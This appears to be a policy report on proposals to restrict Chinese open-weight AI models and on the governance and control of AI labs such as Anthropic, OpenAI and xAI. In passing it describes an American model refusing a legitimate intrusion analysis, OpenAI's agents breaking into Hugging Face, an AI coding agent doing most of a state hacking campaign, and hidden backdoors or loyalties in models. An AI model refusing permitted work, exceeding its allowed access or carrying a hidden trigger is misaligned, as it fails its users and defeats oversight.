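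After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials floated broader measures, including a national emergency declaration to restrict transactions involving Chinese models. In response, 179 AI companies asked the administration to preserve access to open models already available worldwide, with proportionate safeguards, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but favours measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states. The Just Security article calls such measures an indirect way to eliminate open-source competitors. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-source ones.

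The best example of a practical need comes from Hugging Face, the repository that OpenAI's agents broke into that July. Its staff first asked an American closed model to analyse the intrusion, but it refused because its safeguards classified the request as attempted hacking. They then completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, a model from Zhipu, which is on the Entity List. The incident is strong evidence of a need for open-weight models but weaker evidence of a need for Chinese ones, since a capable American open model, which the chairmen also want, might have done as well.

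Open weights also protect users against a foreign government's decisions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, and therefore switched both models off worldwide. Allied governments and companies that relied on them got no notice. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one safeguard, though they consider this option more politically exposed than people commonly assume. A British hospital may find a downloaded Chinese model more dependable than a rented American one, even if it trusts the American developer more.

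Just Security proposes testing every capable model, American or Chinese, for cyber and biological risks and for escape from human control, and allowing only those that pass onto the American market. China already requires developers to submit public AI services for content review. The proposal would hold American and Chinese models to the same standard, but its tests would not look for a hidden loyalty, and even audits designed to find one often fail. As with a ban, anyone who had already downloaded a model that failed would still have it.

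Daniel Remler rejects both a ban and inaction in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wants the government to build up evidence that companies can use to manage the risks. He also wants action against the Chinese developers, whom he accuses of relying on smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation. Slowing these developers might reduce the number of dangerous models released in future, but it would not affect the copies people already have.

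### Why the rule loses its grip

An ownership rule needs a transaction to regulate. CFIUS reviews purchases of shares, and section 889 regulates purchases of equipment. When DoorDash downloads a model, it pays nothing and signs no contract, and the Chinese developer may never learn who has the model. A ban could require American repositories to remove the files, but people could still get them from foreign sites or from one another.

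The rule is also hard to apply when a model passes through several companies. Suppose an American start-up fine-tunes a Chinese base model on insurance claims and renames it. A software company compresses that version and builds it into a billing system, which a hospital buys. The hospital checks who owns the software company and finds only Americans. The Chinese developer is two steps further back, and the software company may not know about it.

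Lawmakers would then have to decide when such a model stops being Chinese. If every model built from a Chinese one counts as Chinese, then Anysphere's Composer 2 is Chinese, however much training Anysphere added. If only the last company to train the model matters, a company could avoid the ban by lightly fine-tuning a Chinese model. Distillation complicates the decision further, because a model trained on another model's answers may contain none of the original weights. A strict rule about origins might have to cover American models trained on Qwen's answers, and by the same logic would make some Chinese models partly American.

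Researchers can sometimes trace a model back to the one it was built from. If both models' weights are public, they can compare them, because light fine-tuning changes weights only slightly. If the product's maker keeps its weights private, outsiders must rely on clues in its behaviour or software, and heavy further training can hide these. An AI bill of materials would make tracing easier if every supplier recorded the base model it started from. It would help little with products already in use, or with suppliers that don't know their base model or lie about it.

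The chairmen compare this to removing Huawei's equipment, a comparison that is only partly right. Derivative models are harder to find than radios, but they are often easier to remove because removal doesn't require work on masts or new hardware. DoorDash, for example, could replace the models in most of its uses almost immediately. Searching thousands of products would be the expensive part, which may explain why the chairmen want better records before the models spread further.

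Selling the company does not help either, because a sale does not change models that people have already downloaded. ByteDance's sale of control could change how TikTok works because someone operates the app every day. But if a Dutch publisher bought Moonshot tomorrow, every existing copy of Kimi K3 would have the same weights, including any backdoor. The relevant owner is whoever controlled the developer when it trained the model, but most ownership rules are based on who owns the company now.

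These restrictions affect attackers least. The House Homeland Security Committee report describes breaches of several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports it cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network defences, which ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers more than a year earlier. Such a block can protect officials' data, but it doesn't stop criminals from downloading a model. The breaches are good evidence that freely available models help attackers, but they do little to support a rule about which models banks may use.

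Attackers may also use models developed in other countries. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect this because the group was using its service. A developer that has published its model's weights, whether American or Chinese, cannot see how people use them or cut off their access, so for this kind of misuse, whether a model is open or closed matters more than where it was developed. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched systems, which the victims could have fixed whatever model the attacker used.

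### Hosted services and local copies

A buyer can use the same Chinese model through the developer's own service or as a downloaded copy, and the developer's country matters much more when the buyer uses the service.

| Risk | Service run by the developer | Copy on the buyer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sees the buyer's data | Yes, every prompt reaches its servers | No, unless the buyer's software sends data out |
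| The model changes after testing | The developer can change it at any time, even for one customer | The weights stay the same until the buyer replaces them |
| The buyer loses access | The developer or its government can end the service | Neither can recall the copy, but either can withhold the next version |
| Training left a slant or a backdoor | Possible | Possible |
| Someone uses a backdoor | The developer, or anyone who knows the trigger | Anyone who knows the trigger and can get text to the model |

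DeepSeek's own service illustrates the first row. It sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Both the Supreme Court's reasoning about TikTok and the disputed duty to help Chinese intelligence apply here, because the developer holds data that the Chinese government might want. The Justice Department's Data Security Program already restricts deals that would give Chinese companies access to large sets of sensitive American data, and WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises data centre developers to check vendor contracts, hiring and investments for such access. The House committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk to users' data.

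A local copy of a model keeps whatever its developer trained into it, including any backdoor that testing missed. War on the Rocks cites a security company's scan that found 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. These files are a separate danger because anyone can upload a model to the site, so a buyer needs to know who uploaded the file as well as which company trained the original.

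The harm a backdoor in a local copy could do depends on what the buyer lets the model do. Airbnb's summariser reads a call and writes a paragraph. A sabotaged version could write misleading summaries, but it could not send data to Hangzhou if Airbnb has cut it off from the internet. The guest assistant is more exposed because any guest could type the trigger, though it could take only the actions Airbnb's software allows. A coding agent such as Cursor's writes programs that other companies install, so a flaw in its code could spread beyond the server where the model runs. An agent with permission to run commands and use the internet could leak data by itself, which removes the main advantage of a local copy.

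A buyer can therefore rely less on the developer's good faith by blocking the model's network access, limiting its permissions and having someone else check its code. These precautions work equally well against unintended flaws in an American model. They are harder to apply in a power grid's control system, where a model may need broad permissions to be useful and one failure could be serious. The chairmen's proposal to keep Chinese models out of high-risk infrastructure functions is much better justified there than in a customer service department.

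China's government has drawn similar conclusions about American models. Its officials may fear dependence on foreign technology and models that their developers could trigger, according to *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), submitted to the congressional commission on China. Chinese authorities recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would allow American surveillance, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so Chinese users can reach it only as a hosted service, and a foreign developer's government has the most to gain when a model is hosted.

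## Who holds the votes at the leading labs, and what limits them

Investment screening does not cover the Americans who control American AI developers. At each of the five companies below, outside investors own a large part of the equity but cannot choose most of the directors.

| Company | Who has control | Their share of the equity | Their votes | Directors they choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | About 10% | 50.1% of the general vote | 3 of 7 |
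| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None in the general vote | 4 of 7 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | 26% | Sole right to appoint directors | All |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | About 42% before the merger with xAI | About 79% before the merger | All |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | About 61% | All |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | A little over 10% | Just over 50% | All, if the two agree |

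The Meta and Alphabet figures date from 2025. The SpaceX figures come from a filing made to telecoms regulators before the February 2026 merger. SpaceX then sold $75 billion of shares to the public in June, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so Musk's percentages will have changed.

Most of these founders rely on shares with extra votes, which are no longer unusual. In 2025, 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites these figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor. Anthropic and OpenAI differ because each also gives power over the board to people who are supposed to put a mission ahead of profit.

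### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for a public share sale, describes five classes of share. The public can buy only Class A, which carries one vote a share. Class N has the same claim on profits but no general vote, and belongs mainly to business partners. Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, all in Class N, according to Zinner. Amazon's shares therefore give it no say in choosing directors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the later 14.6 per cent figure unless the cap is calculated differently.

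The power of Anthropic's seven founders comes from a single Class F share, held by a company they own. The share has no claim on profits and always carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of that equity. Those donations would not reduce the Class F share's votes.

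A majority of the founders who remain in the company that holds the Class F share decides how its votes are cast, so four people are enough while all seven stay. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. If three remain, two of them could cast 50.1 per cent of the vote. Two of the seven, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister.

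Anthropic's founders hold a voting majority that lets them elect three of the company's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its own special share, although one of those seats needs additional approval. Anthropic created the trust because it considered the public benefit corporation form too weak by itself. That form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone outside the company, according to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

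The trust has five seats, and trustees may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. The four trustees in late October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so its influence depends mainly on the directors it selects.

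The filing describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but critics doubt that they have enough of it. Before Stubbs joined, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that the trustees seemed better prepared to judge foreign policy and economic disruption than a loss of control over AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees must be able to tell when a director is accepting a weak safety argument, though they do not need to be able to train a model.

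A right to elect most of the board also gives the trust little control if it leaves a seat empty. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. Jay Kreps, one of them, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. For more than four months the trust's directors could not outvote the others, although the trust could have regained its majority at any time by filling the seat.

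### Who can override the trust

Accounts of who can override Anthropic's trust differ, partly because they describe different documents and partly because the terms have changed. Lawyers who had worked on the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of shareholders could override the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. They called the trust a modest experiment and said the override would protect investors if it went wrong.

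Some readers concluded that the trust was weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited the override and a clause that let the company and large shareholders enforce the trust's terms. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the company's charter, reached almost the opposite conclusion. It found that the trust's share would last until the trust agreed to convert it, and that Anthropic could not remove the share's powers before then.

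Both readings could be correct, because the charter and the trust agreement are separate documents. The pre-listing charter contained no shareholder override, so loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement four days later.

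The listing also changed who holds the votes. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Non-founder employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trust has moved from outside investors towards people who work at Anthropic. This would protect the trust from shareholders who want faster growth, but not from a founder who has the staff's support.

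Outside shareholders also have little chance of enforcing the trust agreement in court. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that an investor or group must have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Those votes exclude the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, and if two thirds of them carry votes, a 10 per cent stake would cost more than $90 billion at the offer price. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold. The trustees' right to enforce it answers one of the earlier doubts about the trust.

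### OpenAI and its Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, held about 27 per cent when the restructuring closed. These stakes are a poor guide to control, because only the Foundation can appoint and remove directors.

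The attorneys general of California and Delaware could demand conditions from OpenAI because state law lets them protect the assets of charities. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI's agreement with California confirms the Foundation's power over the board. It also allows the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model would meet OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware also required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. This goes further than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who have to balance the two.

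Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers these terms stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. Her main concern is that many of the same people sit on both boards and that the potential profits might dazzle them. OpenAI has made two exceptions to this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

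OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a stock market listing, but that the listing might "be a while". Until OpenAI publishes the filing, outsiders cannot check how a listing would affect the Foundation's powers. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried expects that if investors disliked the structure enough to lower OpenAI's share price, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 terms (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

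### Labs under one or two founders

xAI, Meta and Google have no comparable body. Musk founded xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, but the company had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. After the merger, SpaceX's shareholders became the people with a formal say over Grok, and Musk held most of their votes. Zuckerberg can likewise replace Meta's entire board.

Page and Brin, the founders of Google, are in a weaker position because neither has a majority of the votes alone. If they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide. Together they control Google, which competes with Anthropic and owns more than a tenth of it. This is one reason it matters that Google has no vote at Anthropic.

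Directors at these companies can still object to a decision, refuse to approve a contract, or resign, and a listed company may have to disclose why a director left. But directors who depend on one person for re-election will find it hard to stop that person from releasing a model. Events at OpenAI in 2023 raised the question of whether directors with real independence could do so.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

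In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole business. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the for-profit subsidiary, but neither it nor any other investor had a seat on the board. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to do this, and no shareholder had a right to block it.

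Four days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors had also pressed for his return. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company that had valuable models but almost nobody to improve them, and that still depended on Microsoft for computing power.

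The employees had financial reasons to want Altman back, since they had expected to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many may also have trusted him more than the board. The directors did not explain publicly what Altman had been less than candid about, so staff had little to weigh against their loyalty to him.

It is less clear that the crisis was about safety. Gioino writes that safety concerns reportedly contributed to the dismissal, but an independent review found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. The episode is good evidence that a board with full legal power can fail to enforce an unpopular decision, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a board stopped a model's release and published test results showing why. Staff might accept that more readily than the unexplained loss of their chief executive.

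The outcome also shows why the attorneys general's terms may help. A committee can halt a single release without dismissing anyone, so employees would have less reason to leave. But a long delay could still reduce the value of their shares, and a committee that expected a revolt might not use its power.

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and a donor to it, sued over its turn towards profit, seeking to enforce its charitable purpose. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The verdict left in place the structure that the attorneys general had already allowed, in which the Foundation controls a for-profit company.

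### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student at Harvard, studied companies that let people with a social mission, whom they call guardians, override investors. In their paper, which Gioino describes, they identify only three such companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension fund holdings, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value within months. In 2022 Unilever gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories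 it controls, the result the directors had wanted to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can therefore harm investors and their own mission at the same time. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and several safety researchers left. On this view, guardians are weak because their decisions can harm others without harming them, so the people who are harmed will find a way around them.

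Before the listing, Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because investors could end the trust with a supermajority vote, which gave the trustees a reason not to go too far. The founders' new share weakens this argument. If employees and founders now hold the effective power to override the trust, that power can still restrain the trustees, but it no longer gives outside investors much protection against the founders.

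The evidence is also thin. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, one is an ice cream company, not an AI developer, and Anthropic's trust has never had a public dispute with the company's management. The events at OpenAI strengthened its safety oversight in at least one respect, since the 2025 terms give its committee an express power to stop a release. Fried replies that the current directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, because Altman in effect chose them and most serve on both boards.

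Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, argued in the Harvard Business Review after the 2023 crisis that unusual board structures alone are unlikely to withstand the profit motive, because a developer needs investors' money and skilled staff regardless of its charter. He returned to the problem in November 2026, when he discussed Anthropic's filing with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. His argument applies to Anthropic's founders as well as its trustees, because the founders can win every general vote but still need customers to stay and suppliers to lend.

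### What the defenders say

The main defence of founder control is that it protects a lab from investors who want quick returns. While Anthropic's founders agree with one another, public shareholders cannot elect a director against their wishes or replace the chief executive for delaying a model. If an ordinary listed company skipped a profitable release, an activist investor might buy a stake and campaign for new directors.

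Supporters can also point to returns. Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies are better able to demand extra votes, so the difference may reflect which companies adopt such shares. Higher returns also don't show that a company is safer, since a founder can use freedom from investors to spend more on testing or to release a model that investors would have considered too great a legal risk.

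Another argument for the trust is that its trustees hold no equity. They do not get richer when Anthropic releases a model early, so they can judge the risk to the public without weighing it against their own wealth. This is harder for the founders, who would each keep shares worth about $4 billion at the offer price even after giving away 80 per cent of their equity.

A trustee with no money at stake may still be poorly informed or timid. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped select the first trustees, who may therefore understand the mission, or may be reluctant to oppose the people who chose them. Trustees also learn most of what they know about a model from the company they oversee.

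### What the courts can enforce

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet are Delaware companies. Delaware law bars controlling shareholders from using their power to enrich themselves at the expense of the other shareholders. Disputes usually concern controllers who make the company buy something from them or pay them too much.

In March 2025, Delaware made shareholder claims against controllers harder to win with an amendment known as Senate Bill 21. A deal that benefits a controller is now generally safe from challenge if either a committee of disinterested directors or a vote of disinterested shareholders properly approves it. Courts had usually required both before reviewing such deals leniently. A controller who buys out the other shareholders entirely still needs both to get this protection. The amendment also protects controllers from paying damages for carelessness alone. The Delaware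 Supreme Court upheld it in early 2026.

The amendment also narrows who counts as a controller. A controller must now hold a majority of the votes, have the right to choose most of the board, or hold at least a third of the votes and have comparable power over management. In 2024 a Delaware judge treated Musk as Tesla's controller in a dispute over his pay, although he held only about 22 per cent of its shares, a stake that would now fall below the minimum. The state's Supreme Court later restored the pay.

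Under this definition, the founders' company and the trust both appear to control Anthropic, the company because it has most of the general vote and the trust because it chooses most of the directors. The OpenAI Foundation counts as controlling OpenAI for the same reason as the trust.

These duties mainly protect other shareholders' money, though. Suppose a founder has engineers train a chatbot to favour one political candidate. The founder makes no deal with the company, and the slant may cost shareholders nothing. Shareholders could argue that the founder acted in bad faith or exposed the company to legal trouble, but a voter misled by the chatbot would have no claim under Delaware's rules on controllers. The voter would have to rely on another law, such as one on consumer protection.

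Musk's companies are mostly outside Delaware's jurisdiction. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3 per cent, for shareholders who want to sue on its behalf. If SpaceX adopted the full 3 per cent, they would need about $53 billion of shares, based on its value of $1.765 trillion when it listed. Such suits are meant for deals like the February 2026 merger of SpaceX and xAI, because Musk controlled both companies.

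### Who may sue a public benefit corporation

In Delaware, shareholders can sue over how a listed public benefit corporation's directors balanced profit and purpose only if they together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, $2 million was about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November, a tiny fraction of the stake an investor needs to enforce the trust agreement.

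Such a suit is easier to file than to win. Courts treat directors as having met the duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some reasonable person could approve. A board that read a safety report and released the model anyway would usually meet this standard. Courts have decided very few of these cases.

The duty matters most when somebody offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk a bad steward of public debate, they would have breached their duties by refusing an offer as high as his. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered what he would do with the platform. Anthropic's directors therefore have legal grounds to reject a dangerous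 buyer, but the founders would probably decide any shareholder vote on the sale.

Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. Public benefit is also harder to measure than profit. A company could cite it to defend releasing a powerful model early, because the model might cure diseases, or delaying it, because the model might help attackers.

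Listed public benefit corporations have a short track record. They include the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, and all are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Shareholders can also vote to end a company's public benefit status. The board must first propose the change, and since 2020 Delaware has required only an ordinary majority to approve it, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. At Anthropic, the directors appointed by the trust could refuse to propose it.

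State attorneys general can act without owning shares, which makes them the public's most direct representatives at OpenAI. Their special power there comes from the OpenAI Foundation's status as a charity. No charity controls Anthropic, xAI, Meta or Google, so attorneys general must rely on laws that apply to any business when dealing with those companies. Elected attorneys general also have limited staff and may have political reasons to press one company harder than another. The terms with OpenAI will protect the public only if future attorneys general check that the company follows them.

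### Who decides whether to release a model

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive normally makes the decision these structures are meant to restrain. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous abilities, the chief executive and a senior safety official make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Both the board and the trust must approve the assessment, but only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risks other developers already pose.

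That exception matters because a company under competitive pressure is likely to use this argument. The exception gives the trust a direct say on a model, in addition to its power to choose directors. But someone at Anthropic has to decide whether an assessment relies "heavily" on the comparison, and managers who want a quick release have a reason to decide that it does not. Sharma asks who makes sure the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds.

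At OpenAI, an internal group of staff first assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's committee can step in, but only if it learns of the problem in time and is willing to overrule the decision. At both companies, therefore, outside overseers serve as a check on decisions that management has already made.

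Financial pressure can weaken the power to pause without changing anyone's legal rights. Sharma proposes that before approving a launch, boards should ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including its effects on computing bills, promises to customers and executives' pay. If the company could not survive the delay, its power to pause would be hard to use. Rijo reports that Google can tie funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so postponing a model might reduce that funding. The cash from the listing reduces this risk.

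Sharma also recommends that a company name the person who can override a pause and record that person's reasons before the release. This would help a board, a court or a journalist find out later whether an owner intervened. In the Grok episodes, xAI never disclosed who had changed the prompt or why.

### Who checks the founders

Anthropic's founders face a stronger formal check than Musk or Zuckerberg does. The four directors the trust chooses can together outvote the three the founders elect, and a board majority can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive. Musk and Zuckerberg could replace directors who tried to dismiss them, but Anthropic's founders would have to overcome the trust's right to choose its four directors on the board.

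The trust's check is weakest when the trustees share the founders' view. Both might believe, for example, that Anthropic must build a dangerous system before a less careful rival does. The founders and the trust together choose every director, and public shareholders could not outvote them. Requiring trustees to have no financial interest guards against greed but does little to guard against a mistaken belief they share with the founders. Choosing some trustees who disagree with the company's strategy might help.

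The founders may also want to remove a trustee's influence without a public dispute. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, they could ask employees to support changing the trust. Employees who hold a lot of stock would have the same kind of financial motive that OpenAI's staff had in 2023. Needing employees' consent is still an obstacle, because thousands of people would have to hear the proposal, and some joined the company for its safety mission.

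New York's ownership statement will add little information, even if the state counts votes and Anthropic has to name the company that holds the Class F share. The law doesn't require companies to disclose who chooses directors by other means, so the statement may not name the trust.

Employees may be the most effective check on any founder, even one with a majority of the votes. They see changes to a model before outsiders do, and the company cannot train the next model without them. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped bring back their chief executive by threatening to quit, and employees at another company might use the same threat to stop one. A founder can reduce this risk by hiring loyal staff and paying them in shares, but cannot force them to stay.

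Employees can limit the founders' power by threatening to resign, but only while the founders need them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as building AI that can improve AI, and the company's rivals are pursuing similar goals. If AI systems eventually do most of the research, the threat to resign will matter much less.

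## Governments as shareholders and as controllers

A government can also overrule a developer's managers through ordinary shares or a special share that lets it veto certain decisions. Even without shares, it can direct the company through its powers as lawmaker, customer and licensing authority. In 2026 American officials discussed owning part of the leading AI labs, but their strongest measures against one of them, Anthropic, did not depend on owning shares.

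### State shareholdings

| Company | Holder | Stake and price | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | US government | 9.9%, for $8.9 billion | Very little, since it votes with Intel's board on most matters |
| U.S. Steel, 2025 | US government | One special share | Can veto plant closures, moving jobs abroad and other listed steps; appoints one director |
| Beijing ByteDance Technology, 2021 | Three Chinese state bodies | 1%, for about 2 million yuan | Appoints one of three directors |
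| Zhipu, 2025 | State-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu | About 1.8 billion yuan in one month | Terms are private |

In August 2025 the American government took shares in the chip maker Intel in return for paying $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded. The stake came with no board seat, and the government promised to vote with the board, which strengthened Intel's managers against its other shareholders. The government also received the right to buy another 5 per cent cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from doing so. The government was putting pressure on Intel's management before it owned any shares. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his past ties to Chinese companies.

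Other deals followed the same pattern. Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the Commerce Department agreed in May 2026 to give $2.013 billion to IBM, the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing, in exchange for shares. The government's stake in GlobalFoundries was reportedly about 1 per cent.

The discussion reached AI developers in June, when Trump confirmed that officials were considering ways for the public to become "a partner with the companies". White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund that could pay dividends to American households. Deutscher reported that nobody had settled the size of the stakes. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and proposed a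 sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Trump said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics.

Owning half the shares through Sanders's fund would not by itself give the government control. At Anthropic, the founders would still outvote the fund with their special share, and at OpenAI, the Foundation would still choose the directors. Unless Congress also rewrote the companies' charters, the fund would be entitled to a large share of the profits but have little say over the models.

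In China, public money for AI comes from both national and local government. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Two months later the model developer Zhipu raised money from state-backed investors in three cities. Chinese cities compete for technology companies and often invest in them to bring in offices and jobs, so a city's stake is weak evidence that Beijing directs the developer's research. The lack of a state shareholder is not very reassuring either, because China's intelligence law applies to companies regardless of who owns them.

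### Special shares

A golden share gives its holder a veto over specified decisions, whatever the size of the holding. British governments kept golden shares in the 1980s when they privatised companies such as the engine maker Rolls-Royce, mainly to prevent foreign takeovers.

The American government took a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company for $14.9 billion. U.S. Steel now needs consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, cut its promised investment, transfer production abroad or close certain plants. While Donald Trump is president, the company's charter names him, or someone he chooses, as the person who can give that consent. After that, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

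In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but it reversed the decision after the Commerce Secretary reportedly threatened to use the golden share's veto. The government had justified its power over the deal on national security grounds, and within three months it was using that power to keep a particular plant running.

Chinese officials call their version a special management share, which is usually about 1 per cent of a subsidiary with a board seat. State bodies paid 2 million yuan for their stake in a subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the Doubao AI models and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. That sum was trivial beside the group's value, so they evidently wanted the board seat, not the profits. In January 2023 a fund connected to China's internet regulator also took 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary in digital media.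 These holdings are good evidence that the state wants a say over what the two groups publish. They are weaker evidence of a say over how Alibaba trains Qwen, because neither subsidiary was set up to train models.

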